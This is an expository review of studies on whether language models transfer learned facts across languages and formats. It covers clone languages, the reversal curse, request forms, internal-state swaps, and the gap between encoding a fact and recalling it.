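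Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters on as many as eight copies of English. They added translation pairs, in which the same passage appears in one copy and then in another, and the models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly. With two copies, this didn't help the models share what they learned from the rest of the text across copies. With eight, it helped once translations made up enough of the training data, which was half for the largest model.

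A model can therefore translate between two equivalent tokens without using their equivalence when it learns from ordinary text. In that case it meets one of the two conditions in the definition of a language-independent concept but not the other. Gaber and colleagues' mixed sentences may have worked better than translation pairs because they put twin tokens in the same contexts, whereas translation pairs keep each twin in its own passage.

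### How far the results reach

CL_eq has so far been measured only in models trained on an even split, and Schäfer and colleagues measured text prediction rather than facts. It remains open whether facts would cross more easily between clones if one copy dominated, as English dominates much real training data. Each of Gaber and colleagues' scores comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs was too expensive, but the main pattern reappeared with a second set of facts about people with ordinary names.

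Each fact linked just one name to one attribute, and each model learned only two languages. Neither the English half nor the Arabic half contained translations of documents in the other. Real web text includes translated pages, bilingual dictionaries and English words in Arabic sentences, any of which could help a model match words. Giving both clones the same documents made no difference, so parallel content alone may not be enough if nothing marks which passages correspond.

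Oji and colleagues' Persian experiment shows that separate scripts don't always reduce transfer to almost nothing, even in a model only somewhat larger than the smaller of Gaber and colleagues' models. But Oji and colleagues' model learned English before Persian, and it did best on subjects mentioned at least 100,000 times in English. Gaber and colleagues' models learned their two languages at the same time and were trained on each invented fact at most about a thousand times in each language.

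## Why can facts fail to cross when names and answers are shared?

Clone languages share no tokens, so a model can't recognize a name from one copy in the other. Giving both languages the same names and answers removes that obstacle, but facts can still fail to cross. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, trained small models on two artificial languages that differed only in the words around the names and answers. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they learned them in, but some recalled fewer than half in the other.

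### Two languages with the same names and cities

Most of the models had about 2 million parameters and were trained from scratch on the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. The names, the 100 cities and the 50 years had the same tokens in both languages. Everything else in a sentence came from a template, a fixed string of random words with gaps for the name and the answer. Each language usually had five templates for each kind of fact, and the two languages' templates shared no tokens.

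In one dataset, Luke Dunn's birth appears only in language 1, in sentences such as "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton". The in-language test uses a language 1 template that never appeared with this fact in training. The cross-language test uses a language 0 template, such as "1922 cel 117 Luke Dunn top Barcel", which the model should complete with "Edmonton". The model has seen both templates many times with other people's names. Between 0% and 30% of the facts were *parallel*, meaning they appeared in both languages in the training text.

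In-language recall exceeded 99%, while cross-language recall ranged from 40% to 100%. Even 40% is far above guessing, which would be right 1% of the time for cities and at most 5% for years. But sharing the name and the answer across languages doesn't guarantee transfer. A simple association between "Luke Dunn" and "Edmonton" would help equally in both languages, so what the weaker models learned must also have depended on the words around the name.

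It didn't depend on particular words, though. In the standard data, no two templates share tokens, even within a language, so the new language 1 template had no more wording in common with the training sentences about Dunn than the language 0 template did. The templates of one language were linked only because the training text stated the same facts in several of them. Models transferred facts almost perfectly between templates linked this way, so a lack of shared wording can't explain the cross-language failures by itself.

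### Why a model separates the languages

Blum and colleagues attribute the failures to two properties of the training text. *Informativeness* is how much the language of a text helps predict the answer. *Extractability* is how easily a model can detect the language. If both are high, they argue, the model learns to represent the language early, and its representations of facts then separate by language.

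Even in artificial data, language is by chance somewhat informative about where a person was born. The dataset with Luke Dunn contains 2,000 births and deaths, so about ten people are born in each city. Suppose seven of Edmonton's ten appear in language 1 and three in language 0, with 500 births in each language overall. Edmonton is then the birthplace of 1.4% of the people in language 1 but only 0.6% of those in language 0. A model that detects the language can use this difference before it has learned anything about Dunn. Real languages differ more, since Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do.

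Models tend to learn such regularities before individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found that they first learned how common each answer was overall. The models learned about individuals only after a plateau in performance, which lasted longer almost in proportion to the number of people. Early in training, the models gave less weight to names than to the words that indicate what kind of detail comes next. In Blum and colleagues' data, those are the template words, which also reveal the language.

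Together, these findings suggest how separation happens:

1. The model learns which answers are common after which template words, and so comes to represent the language.
2. Its internal state just before the answer now differs between languages, even for the same fact.
3. When it starts to learn about individuals, it links "Edmonton" to the state that Dunn's name produces among language 1 words.
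4. A language 0 template produces a different state, so the link works less well or not at all.

Blum and colleagues observed the separation by comparing internal states during training. Two models learned the same facts, but 30% of the facts were parallel for one model and 8% for the other. The 8% model went through an early stage in which its internal states were more similar for sentences in the same language than for sentences with the same meaning. Only the 30% model reached perfect cross-language recall. The comparison supports the first two steps more directly than the last two, because the researchers didn't alter the internal states to see whether recall changed.

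### The unification score

To measure how far a model has separated its languages, Blum and colleagues defined a language unification score:

unification score = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X stands for the model's internal states when it reads a fact in one language, and Y for its states when it reads the same fact in the other. The function sim is the average cosine similarity between states. If sentences stating the same fact have an average similarity of 0.9 within a language and 0.45 across languages, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that the states are as similar across languages as they are within one.

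Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-language accuracy, and a version based on gradients, the weight changes that training on each example would produce, had a correlation of 0.94. Blum and colleagues also tested whether the score could be used to choose models. They repeatedly drew a third of 110 runs and picked the run with the highest score from each draw. This worked about as well as picking with a small cross-language test.

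These correlations don't establish that unification causes transfer. The runs differed in their share of parallel facts, which also correlated strongly with accuracy and could have raised both unification and transfer. A high unification score can also be misleading, since an untrained model scores about 1 because it can't yet tell the languages apart. Blum and colleagues therefore multiply the score by in-language accuracy when choosing among stages of training.

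A low similarity score can also mislead, because a model could get one even if it recalls facts through a shared representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output an easy property of their input (the value of one number) and a hard one (whether the sum of four numbers was odd or even). The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Language is usually easy to detect, so it could dominate a similarity score in the same way.

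### Changing the data and the tokenizer

The best evidence comes from experiments that changed informativeness or extractability directly. To vary informativeness, Blum and colleagues took a dataset with few parallel facts and added the same new facts in two ways. In the balanced version, they added each fact in the language where its answer was rarer, until every answer was equally common in both languages. In the imbalanced version, they added each fact in the language where its answer was already more common.

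Cross-language accuracy was consistently lowest with the imbalanced data. Balancing the data helped even when there were no parallel facts. Parallel facts may help partly by making answers equally common in both languages.

Some of the loss may have a simpler cause than separate storage. If most people born in Edmonton appear in language 1, most cross-language questions whose answer is Edmonton are in language 0, where that answer is rare. The model then gives Edmonton a lower probability, even if it has stored the fact in a shared form.

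To vary extractability, the researchers changed the tokenizer. In the default setup, each word is one token, so a single template word reveals the language. They switched to a character-level tokenizer and wrote all templates in lower case, so that a model had to combine many letters to detect the language. For comparison, they kept the same tokenizer and sentences but wrote one language's templates in upper case. With the same share of parallel facts, models trained on the all-lower-case templates consistently had the highest cross-language accuracy.

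Upper case makes the language obvious, but it also removes the letters the two sets of templates shared, so this comparison can't fully separate extractability from token overlap. Another experiment avoids this problem by adding more templates, which made it harder to work out which ones belonged to the same language. This substantially raised cross-language accuracy without adding any overlap, while training on ten times as many facts, or for ten times as long, did not help. More varied wording may have other benefits, but together the two experiments are fairly good evidence for extractability.

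Languages can also separate when a text's language does not help predict its content. Gaber and colleagues' clone languages stayed separate even when both copies contained the same documents. However, tracking the language still helps a clone model predict the next token, because the language determines which set of tokens that token comes from.

### Why years may cross more easily than cities

One of Blum and colleagues' models had perfect cross-language recall for years but not for cities, possibly because of how the data was designed. Birth years and death years come from separate lists, so a model can use the answers to identify which templates are about births. Cities of birth and death come from the same list. Without parallel facts, the model has almost no way to determine whether a language 0 template is about where Dunn was born or where he died. It might have learned both cities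 in a form that transfers across languages and still give the wrong one.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied this kind of ambiguity with arithmetic. They trained models to add the numbers 0 to 112 in two languages that had separate tokens for every number. Sums wrapped around like hours on a clock, so 112 + 1 gave 0. There are 12,656 ways to match the numbers of one language with those of the other while keeping every sum correct, so addition alone can't determine the right match. The models learned to add in both languages, but their internal representations of the same answer were unrelated across the two languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015.

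When the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, only one match remained possible, and the similarity rose to 0.843. Parallel facts can similarly narrow the possible matches between the city templates. If the training text states one person's birthplace in both languages, and that person died somewhere else, the model can learn which templates mean the same thing.

### A fact with a language attached

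A fact that a model recalls in only one language fits neither of the two hypotheses well. Blum and colleagues' weaker models recalled Dunn's birthplace in language 1 wordings they had never seen with his name, so they had learned more than a surface form. But their internal state depended on the language, so they lacked a language-independent concept. It is more accurate to say they had learned that, if the text is in language 1, Dunn was born in Edmonton. Similarly, Dorrick's model might rhyme in answer to any English question, however worded, but never in Spanish.

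A condition like this is useless for birthplaces, but language is often a reasonable guide to content. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to call in an emergency probably needs a different answer from someone who asks in German. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models adapt too little to the language of a prompt, and do better when the prompt states the cultural context.

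Representing the language of a text doesn't have to block transfer, either. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) shows that the language is recoverable from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but the same layers could also represent language-independent concepts. If one part of the internal state represents Dunn and another represents the language, the model can recall his birthplace in a different language as long as recall depends only on the part about Dunn.

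More similar representations don't guarantee better transfer in larger models. Von Rad and colleagues trained 39 models with a billion parameters each and varied the share of the tokenizer's vocabulary given to the languages in use. A larger share generally made the internal states for translated sentences more alike and increased the sharing of neurons that help recall a fact. In the English–Arabic models with the least suitable tokenizer, disabling the neurons identified in the other language did 10% as much damage as disabling a language's own neurons. With the most suitable tokenizer, it did 33% as much. Yet the benefit of adding English training text hardly changed. The researchers measured this benefit by how well a model predicts ordinary text, so the transfer of individual facts could still have improved.

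Blum and colleagues' experiments are far from ordinary language. They used only two languages, which had no grammar, and each answer was spelled the same in both. Models a tenth or ten times the usual size behaved similarly, but every question asked for a single stored detail. The results therefore don't show whether unification would help a model combine several facts or act on a description, as Dorrick's model must.

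### Overlap and consistency in open models

To connect their findings with real languages, Blum and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' comparison of vocabulary overlap and factual consistency on four more recent open models: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. They measured each language's overlap with English on 2,000 translated sentences. The correlation between overlap and consistency averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. Overlap therefore accounts for about 18% to 72% of the variation in consistency (the square of the correlation), depending on the model.

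The pattern was even less stable with other source languages. Overlap accounted for almost none of the variation in accuracy for facts from Japanese or Chinese and 99.5% of it for facts from French, though the French figure is based on only 45 data points.

Shared sources could explain part of this correlation, as with Qi and colleagues' original one. Even if overlap itself matters, we can't tell why from the correlation. Shared tokens might connect a fact in one language directly to the same fact in another, or they might make the languages harder to tell apart, as Blum and colleagues propose.

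In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, sharing the tokens with more similar meanings helped much more on an Arabic reading test than sharing the rest (an F1 of 29.0 against 9.5, with 6.1 for no shared tokens). The same was true on XNLI. Sharing the rest should better hide which language the text is in, because those tokens make up more of the text, so matching meanings seem to have mattered more here. But the reading test supplies a passage that contains the answer, so it doesn't measure whether the model can recall facts.

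Blum and colleagues also suggest that larger vocabularies make languages easier to tell apart, which should reduce transfer. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) compares two similar models with vocabularies of about 250,000 and 900,000 tokens, and finds that the one with the larger vocabulary is slightly more consistent. This is the opposite of what we would expect from extractability alone, though a small difference between two separately trained models is weak evidence.

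## What happens when the language stays the same and only the format changes?

A test that changes the format but not the language rules out missing token overlap, bad translation and weak command of a second language as explanations for a failure. Suppose a model learns an English sentence about a capital city and then fails an English question about it. The sentence and the question spell the country's name the same way and share most of their other tokens, and neither is a translation. Whatever causes the failure may also lower cross-lingual scores, because a foreign-language question usually differs from the training text in format too.

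### Biographies a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

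The models had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, but they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. They did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the birth date always came right after the name. Larger models and longer training didn't help, but more varied biographies did:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with new wording but the same order | 41% |
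| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with new wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Translating biographies into French to add variety raised accuracy to about 40%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, a classifier could identify the employer almost perfectly right after the person's name. The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned something like "a person with this birth date, university and major works at Meta", so a question that gave only the name didn't include the details it needed to retrieve the employer.

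The timing of the questions mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography.

### The reversal curse

Changing the order of the words can be enough to make a model fail. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded in 30 ways. The name always came first for some facts and the description for others. The table shows how often the largest model answered correctly when the question kept that order or reversed it.

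| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed "A Journey Through Time", the model gave Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Varied wording didn't help, and neither did training on other facts in both orders. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in their prompt.

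Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it identified their celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because the researchers couldn't check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

The usual explanation is that most language models learn only to predict what comes next. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, such a model breaks the probability of a text into predictions that each use only the preceding tokens:

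P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Training on the sentence about Barrington therefore teaches the model to predict the title from the name, but doesn't directly train it to predict the name from the title.

Changing the training procedure can reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forward and backward while keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

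A model may pass a reversal test by storing each direction of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words. BERT then answered 86.4% of the reverse questions about the invented celebrities correctly, and Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when training never hid the names that the reverse questions asked for. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse also stayed far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models stored two separate entries, although their analysis could have missed a more complicated link between them.

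### Learning how to retrieve before learning the fact

These results leave open whether a model that fails has learned the fact poorly or can't retrieve it through the new wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated these possibilities by training models in two stages. They call each way of asking for a fact a *request form*. "The capital of X is" and "- Capital of X:" are two request forms for the same fact.

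In the first stage, they trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. The *statement-only* model was trained only on sentences like "The capital of A is B." The *five-form* model was trained on the same facts written as statements, key-value lines ("Capital of A: B."), questions with answers, short dialogues and commands ("Name the capital of A: B."). In the second stage, they trained both models identically on 1,000 new pairs, all written as statements, with each new fact appearing about eleven times. The table shows how often the models then produced the right capital for 300 of the new countries, averaged over eight runs.

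| Request form | Statement-only model | Five-form model |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

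Both models had learned the new facts about equally well by every measure that used the trained form. On the list form (bottom row), the statement-only model never succeeded, while the other almost always did. Weak learning probably doesn't explain this difference, since the statement-only model stayed at 0.0% even with four times as much second-stage training.

The first stage worked even when its facts were false or weren't about capitals. When Jang and colleagues gave every country in the first stage another country's capital, the model later retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals through the list form. This corpus used only key-value lines, so the lower score may reflect less variety rather than the wrong answers. When the first stage taught currencies instead of capitals, the model retrieved 90.0%.

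However, the list form is only the key-value line from the first stage with a hyphen in front, and "The capital of X:" closely resembles the command. The five-form model did much worse with "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of adjacent tokens with any form from the first stage. So the model had learned to retrieve new facts mainly through forms it had practiced or very similar ones, and much less through any wording with the right meaning.

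Without varied first-stage training, writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms also raised list-form accuracy on the other facts, from 0.0% to 38.1%. Rewriting the same share as ordinary paraphrases raised it only to 0.3%.

Other models showed the same pattern but started from different levels. Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.8% on the list form without practice in other forms and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3%, while both scored 99.7% with practice. Qwen had evidently learned much of what Pythia lacked during pretraining, so the smallest model's complete failure shouldn't be taken as typical.

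### The state just before the answer

A model computes the first token of its answer from the internal state at the last token of the request. Jang and colleagues call this the *context state*. They gave the statement-only model the list form and replaced the context state in one layer with the state that "The capital of X is" produces. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap, from the list form into the statement form, lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%.

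Replacing the context state with one from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did using one from a request about a currency (94.6%). Neither could have supplied the right capital, so the model must have retrieved it from its own weights using the country's name in the list request. A random state of the same size restored nothing.

Much of the effect comes from the last word. Rewriting the list request to end in "is" instead of a colon gave 94.8% without any intervention. In the layer that gave 96.3%, even a state taken from "The weather today is" restored 73.4%. Two layers later, it restored only 1.8%, while states from requests that named a country still restored 70% to 78%, so by then the useful information was no longer just the word "is".

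Jang and colleagues also changed the context state during learning. They trained the model on the same statements as before, but just before each answer they shifted its state toward the one that a list, a key-value line or a question would produce. They stopped shifting it once training ended. The table shows accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to calculate the shift.

| Model | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward other forms |
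|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

The text was identical in every condition, so a model's internal state when it learns a fact affects how it can recall that fact later. Blum and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism for languages but didn't alter the internal states to test it. These experiments did alter internal states, but they tested request forms, not languages.

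### When the final words decide

For the statement-only model, Jang and colleagues could largely predict success by counting how many of the final words of "The capital of X is" also ended the new request. They chose sixteen request forms in advance:

| Final words in common | Average accuracy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | "- Capital of X:" (0.0%) |
| "is" | 2% | "For X, the capital is" (2.2%) |
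| "X is" | 42% | "The capital in X is" (89.1%), "The chief city in X is" (8.5%) |
| "of X is" | 59% | "The capital city of X is" (88.5%), "The seat of government of X is" (35.9%) |
| "capital of X is" | 97% | "Indeed, the capital of X is" (99.5%) |

This favors a surface account of retrieval. "For X, the capital is" almost always failed, even though it means the same as the training sentence and uses all of its main words. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request had no comparable effect. Meaning may still play some part, since "seat of government" worked about a third of the time even though it never appeared in the training sentences.

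An extreme case of this dependence appears in *Writability and the Pathway* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which attached a table to GPT-2 and wrote 50 invented facts into it. The system looks up entries by the last two or three tokens of the text so far. It completed every trained sentence correctly, but when asked questions about the same facts, it mentioned the right answer only 5.3% of the time.

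Much larger models can have the same problem. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) repeatedly trained some of the later layers of Qwen3.8-27B on 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer layout. The model then answered 78% of reworded questions in that layout, but only 30% when they went through the chat template, which adds markers around each turn of a conversation and so changes the tokens just before the answer. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% in the chat layout. Some of the loss may be general damage from the training, because similar training made a smaller model worse at mathematics problems.

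### Random sequences in Wikipedia and in stories

A language model can learn to associate even a meaningless string of tokens with the kind of text around it. Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models*, made up 64 random sequences of 8 to 512 tokens. They inserted half of them into Wikipedia articles and half into simple children's stories, 8,192 times each, and trained a model on both. They then placed the first few tokens of a sequence at the end of a passage from either source and measured how much probability the model gave to the rest.

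They report the average log probability per token. Multiplying it by 200 and exponentiating gives the approximate chance that the model would complete 200 tokens without an error. When a sequence appeared in its usual kind of text, this chance was above 99.5% in every condition below.

| Training | Wikipedia sequence in a story | Story sequence in a Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts, with extended training | 39% | 5% |
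| Half of the sequences also inserted 2,048 times each in the other source | 86% | 64% |
| The same, but 8,192 times each | 99% | 94% |
| CASCADE | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The second and third rows cover sequences that the model had still seen in only one source, so practice with some sequences helped with others, as it did with request forms. Zhou and Zhang consider this much rewriting impractical for real training data.

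Their own method, CASCADE, trains the model on overlapping windows of different lengths, from 8 tokens to 1,024. A window about as long as the sequence contains little of the surrounding article or story, so the model can't rely on it. At test time, CASCADE also combines predictions from windows of different lengths, and the shorter ones leave out most of the passage. Some of its success therefore comes from showing the model less of the format around the sequence.

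The sequences have no meaning, so a model can learn them only as surface forms. The test also used the same opening tokens that the model had learned. Poor transfer between formats can therefore occur even when the important tokens match exactly, and it doesn't show whether the model learned a surface form or a concept.

### Training on several formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice exam questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings in each format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right. They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on some of the questions and tested it on others.

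| Training | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Solved in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Extra multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

The second and third rows used the same amount of training data, so the difference between their results comes from the variety of formats. The larger GLM4-32B solved 26.0% in all four formats before fine-tuning and 31.1% afterward.

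However, the low share of questions solved in all four formats exaggerates the format problem. Before training, GLM4-9B correctly answered only 24.8% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, so it couldn't have solved more than that in all four. A multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, and a model may recognize an answer that it couldn't recall. Liu and colleagues also report that GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one format, but random guessing would solve half of them in the true-or-false format alone.

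### What a failure says about storage and retrieval

A model that fails after a change of format may still have stored the fact. The swap experiment shows this for the statement-only model, and Dai, Rao and colleagues found something similar for questions that combine two memorized facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), they copied a model's internal state from one layer to another while it worked on such a question. This raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B on biomedical facts from 12.4% to 50.4%. They picked the layers that worked best, so 50.4% is an upper limit, but the copied state contained nothing from outside the model.

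Sometimes the problem is in what the model stored. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were trained to answer questions about 50,000 people but still couldn't answer them about the rest, because they hadn't linked the details to the names. GPT-3 showed no trace of the reversed facts even in its probabilities. A model may also learn a fact too weakly to recall it when the wording changes. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) reports that as researchers added more facts to a 32-billion-parameter model, its performance declined on reworded questions before it declined on direct ones.

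Storage and retrieval also overlap, since shifting the context state during training changed later recall. The five-form model may therefore have stored the new facts differently from the statement-only model, even though both read the same sentences. The statement-only model seems to have stored a link to the capital that works when both the country's name and a state like the one "is" produces are present. This link is more than a memorized string, because the model could use it after unfamiliar openings, but it doesn't work for every request with the right meaning.

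In a cross-lingual test, a Spanish question changes both the language and the words just before the answer, so a model might fail it for the same reason that Pythia failed "- Capital of X:". Experimenters can check by also testing the model in the training language, with a request that ends differently from the training text. If the model fails that test too, its failure in Spanish is weak evidence of a barrier between languages.

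## Is the fact missing in the second language, or present but not retrieved?

Suppose a model correctly answers in German that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but gets the same question wrong in Korean. The fact must be somewhere in the model's weights, since the German question retrieves it. Perhaps only German text can retrieve it, in which case the fact is missing in Korean and the model would have to learn it again in that language. Or perhaps the Korean question could retrieve it, but usually doesn't.

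Models get many facts right in one language but not in another. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7 billion parameters on facts in 13 languages. On average, the models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one.

An experimenter can tell the two possibilities apart by helping the model with the Korean question without giving it the answer. If the model then answers correctly, the answer must have come from its weights, unless a hint made it easy to guess. To check for guessing, a good experiment also tries the help on facts the model never learned, or compares it with a similar hint that contains nothing useful.

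### Recall within one language

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall in English, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had *encoded* a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the answer appears, about 116 words on average. They then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question that replaced the last sentence. To test whether it *knew* the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's order and two reversed it, as in "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

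The model answered everything eight times. If g(q) is the share of its gradable answers to q that were correct, the definitions are:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the article

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. Smaller models more often lacked the facts altogether. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%.

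The definition of knowing is much stricter than that of encoding, which widens the gap between them. The reversal curse accounts for part of that gap, since GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. Yet in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Rare facts were also mostly encoded but harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited articles and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

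Letting a model reason in writing before it answers can help it recall a fact without adding outside information. Models trained to reason this way recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't directly recall, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The comparison isn't perfect, because encoded facts may also be easier to guess. But each question asked for a single fact and left little to work out, so most of the recovered answers probably came from memory.

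All of these questions were in English. A Korean question differs more from a German article than a reversed English question does from an English article, so similar recall failures across languages would not be surprising.

### The script barrier in reasoning models

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, looked for such failures in five open reasoning models. They used ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, another set of questions about local knowledge. They fit a regression to predict whether each answer would be correct. Its inputs were the model, the source language, the model's reading comprehension in the question language, and whether the source and question languages were the same, belonged to one family or shared a script.

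Sharing a script raised the chance of a right answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the regression included script, neither a shared language family nor a shared language made a significant difference. Asking about a German fact in German therefore had no clear advantage over asking in Spanish, apart from any difference in how well the model reads the two languages.

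Part of the effect could come from the translated questions. Rare names often have no agreed spelling in another script, so a translated question may fail to identify its subject.

Bandarkar and colleagues then gave three of the models the name of the question's main subject in its source language. The models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. The researchers started this reasoning with a sentence like "Okay, the key entity of the question in its source language is", followed by the name. In the control condition, they left the name out. The table shows accuracy on ECLeKTic.

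| Model | Same script, no name | Same script, with name | Different script, no name | Different script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.8% | 25.1% | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.7% | 32.7% | 26.1% | 28.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 30.1% | 31.2% | 22.6% | 24.7% |

Adding the name raised scores by about 2 points across scripts and half a point within a script. On average, it narrowed the gap between the two kinds of question from 6.5 points to 5.0, a reduction of a little under a quarter.

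The name doesn't state the answer, and the control shows that the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the gain, so some of the recovered facts were probably already in the weights. But the original spelling also reveals which language the fact comes from, and Goldman and colleagues found that this information alone helps. The original name can also repair a badly translated question by correcting a bad transliteration. Translation problems could therefore explain part of the gain, although Bandarkar and colleagues argue that these problems affect only their regression, since the later experiments measure improvement.

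They also fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about which original name a transliterated name might stand for. This raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic from 18.1% to 18.9%, and from 15.1% to 16.3% in languages that don't use the Latin script. The gains are small, but the model had to find the original names by itself.

### Borrowing the state of the English prompt

A more direct way to help the model is to replace part of its internal state. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in another language. They ran the model on both versions and copied its state at one token and one layer from the English run into the same place in the other run. On 148 Italian reading-comprehension questions, copying the state at the next-to-last token in layer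 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers.

The copied state may have contained the answer. By the end of the English prompt, the model has processed the passage, the question and the options, so its state may already encode the choice of option B, and copying the state would copy that choice too. In the extreme case, copying the last token's state in the final layer corrects nearly every answer, because the model computes its output directly from that state.

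Ravisankar and colleagues tested whether the answer's letter alone could explain the corrections by copying states from unrelated English questions whose correct option had the same letter. In layer 14, 41.2% of the Italian answers became correct only with the state from the matching question. Another 27.7% became correct with either state, so the letter may have been enough for those.

Even the 41.2% may include answers carried over from the English state. The control rules out carrying over the letter B, but not the content of option B. For example, if the English state represents the idea that the river flooded, the model only has to find the Italian option that mentions a flood. The questions also came with a passage containing the answer, so the experiment tests understanding more than recall of stored facts.

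To test a stored fact, one could copy a state from an English question about a different person into the model's run on the Korean question. Jang and colleagues did the equivalent for request forms, and a state copied from a question about a different country still restored the right capital. If a state from an English question about another actor's German voice restored "Tobias Meister" in Korean, the name couldn't have come from the copied state.

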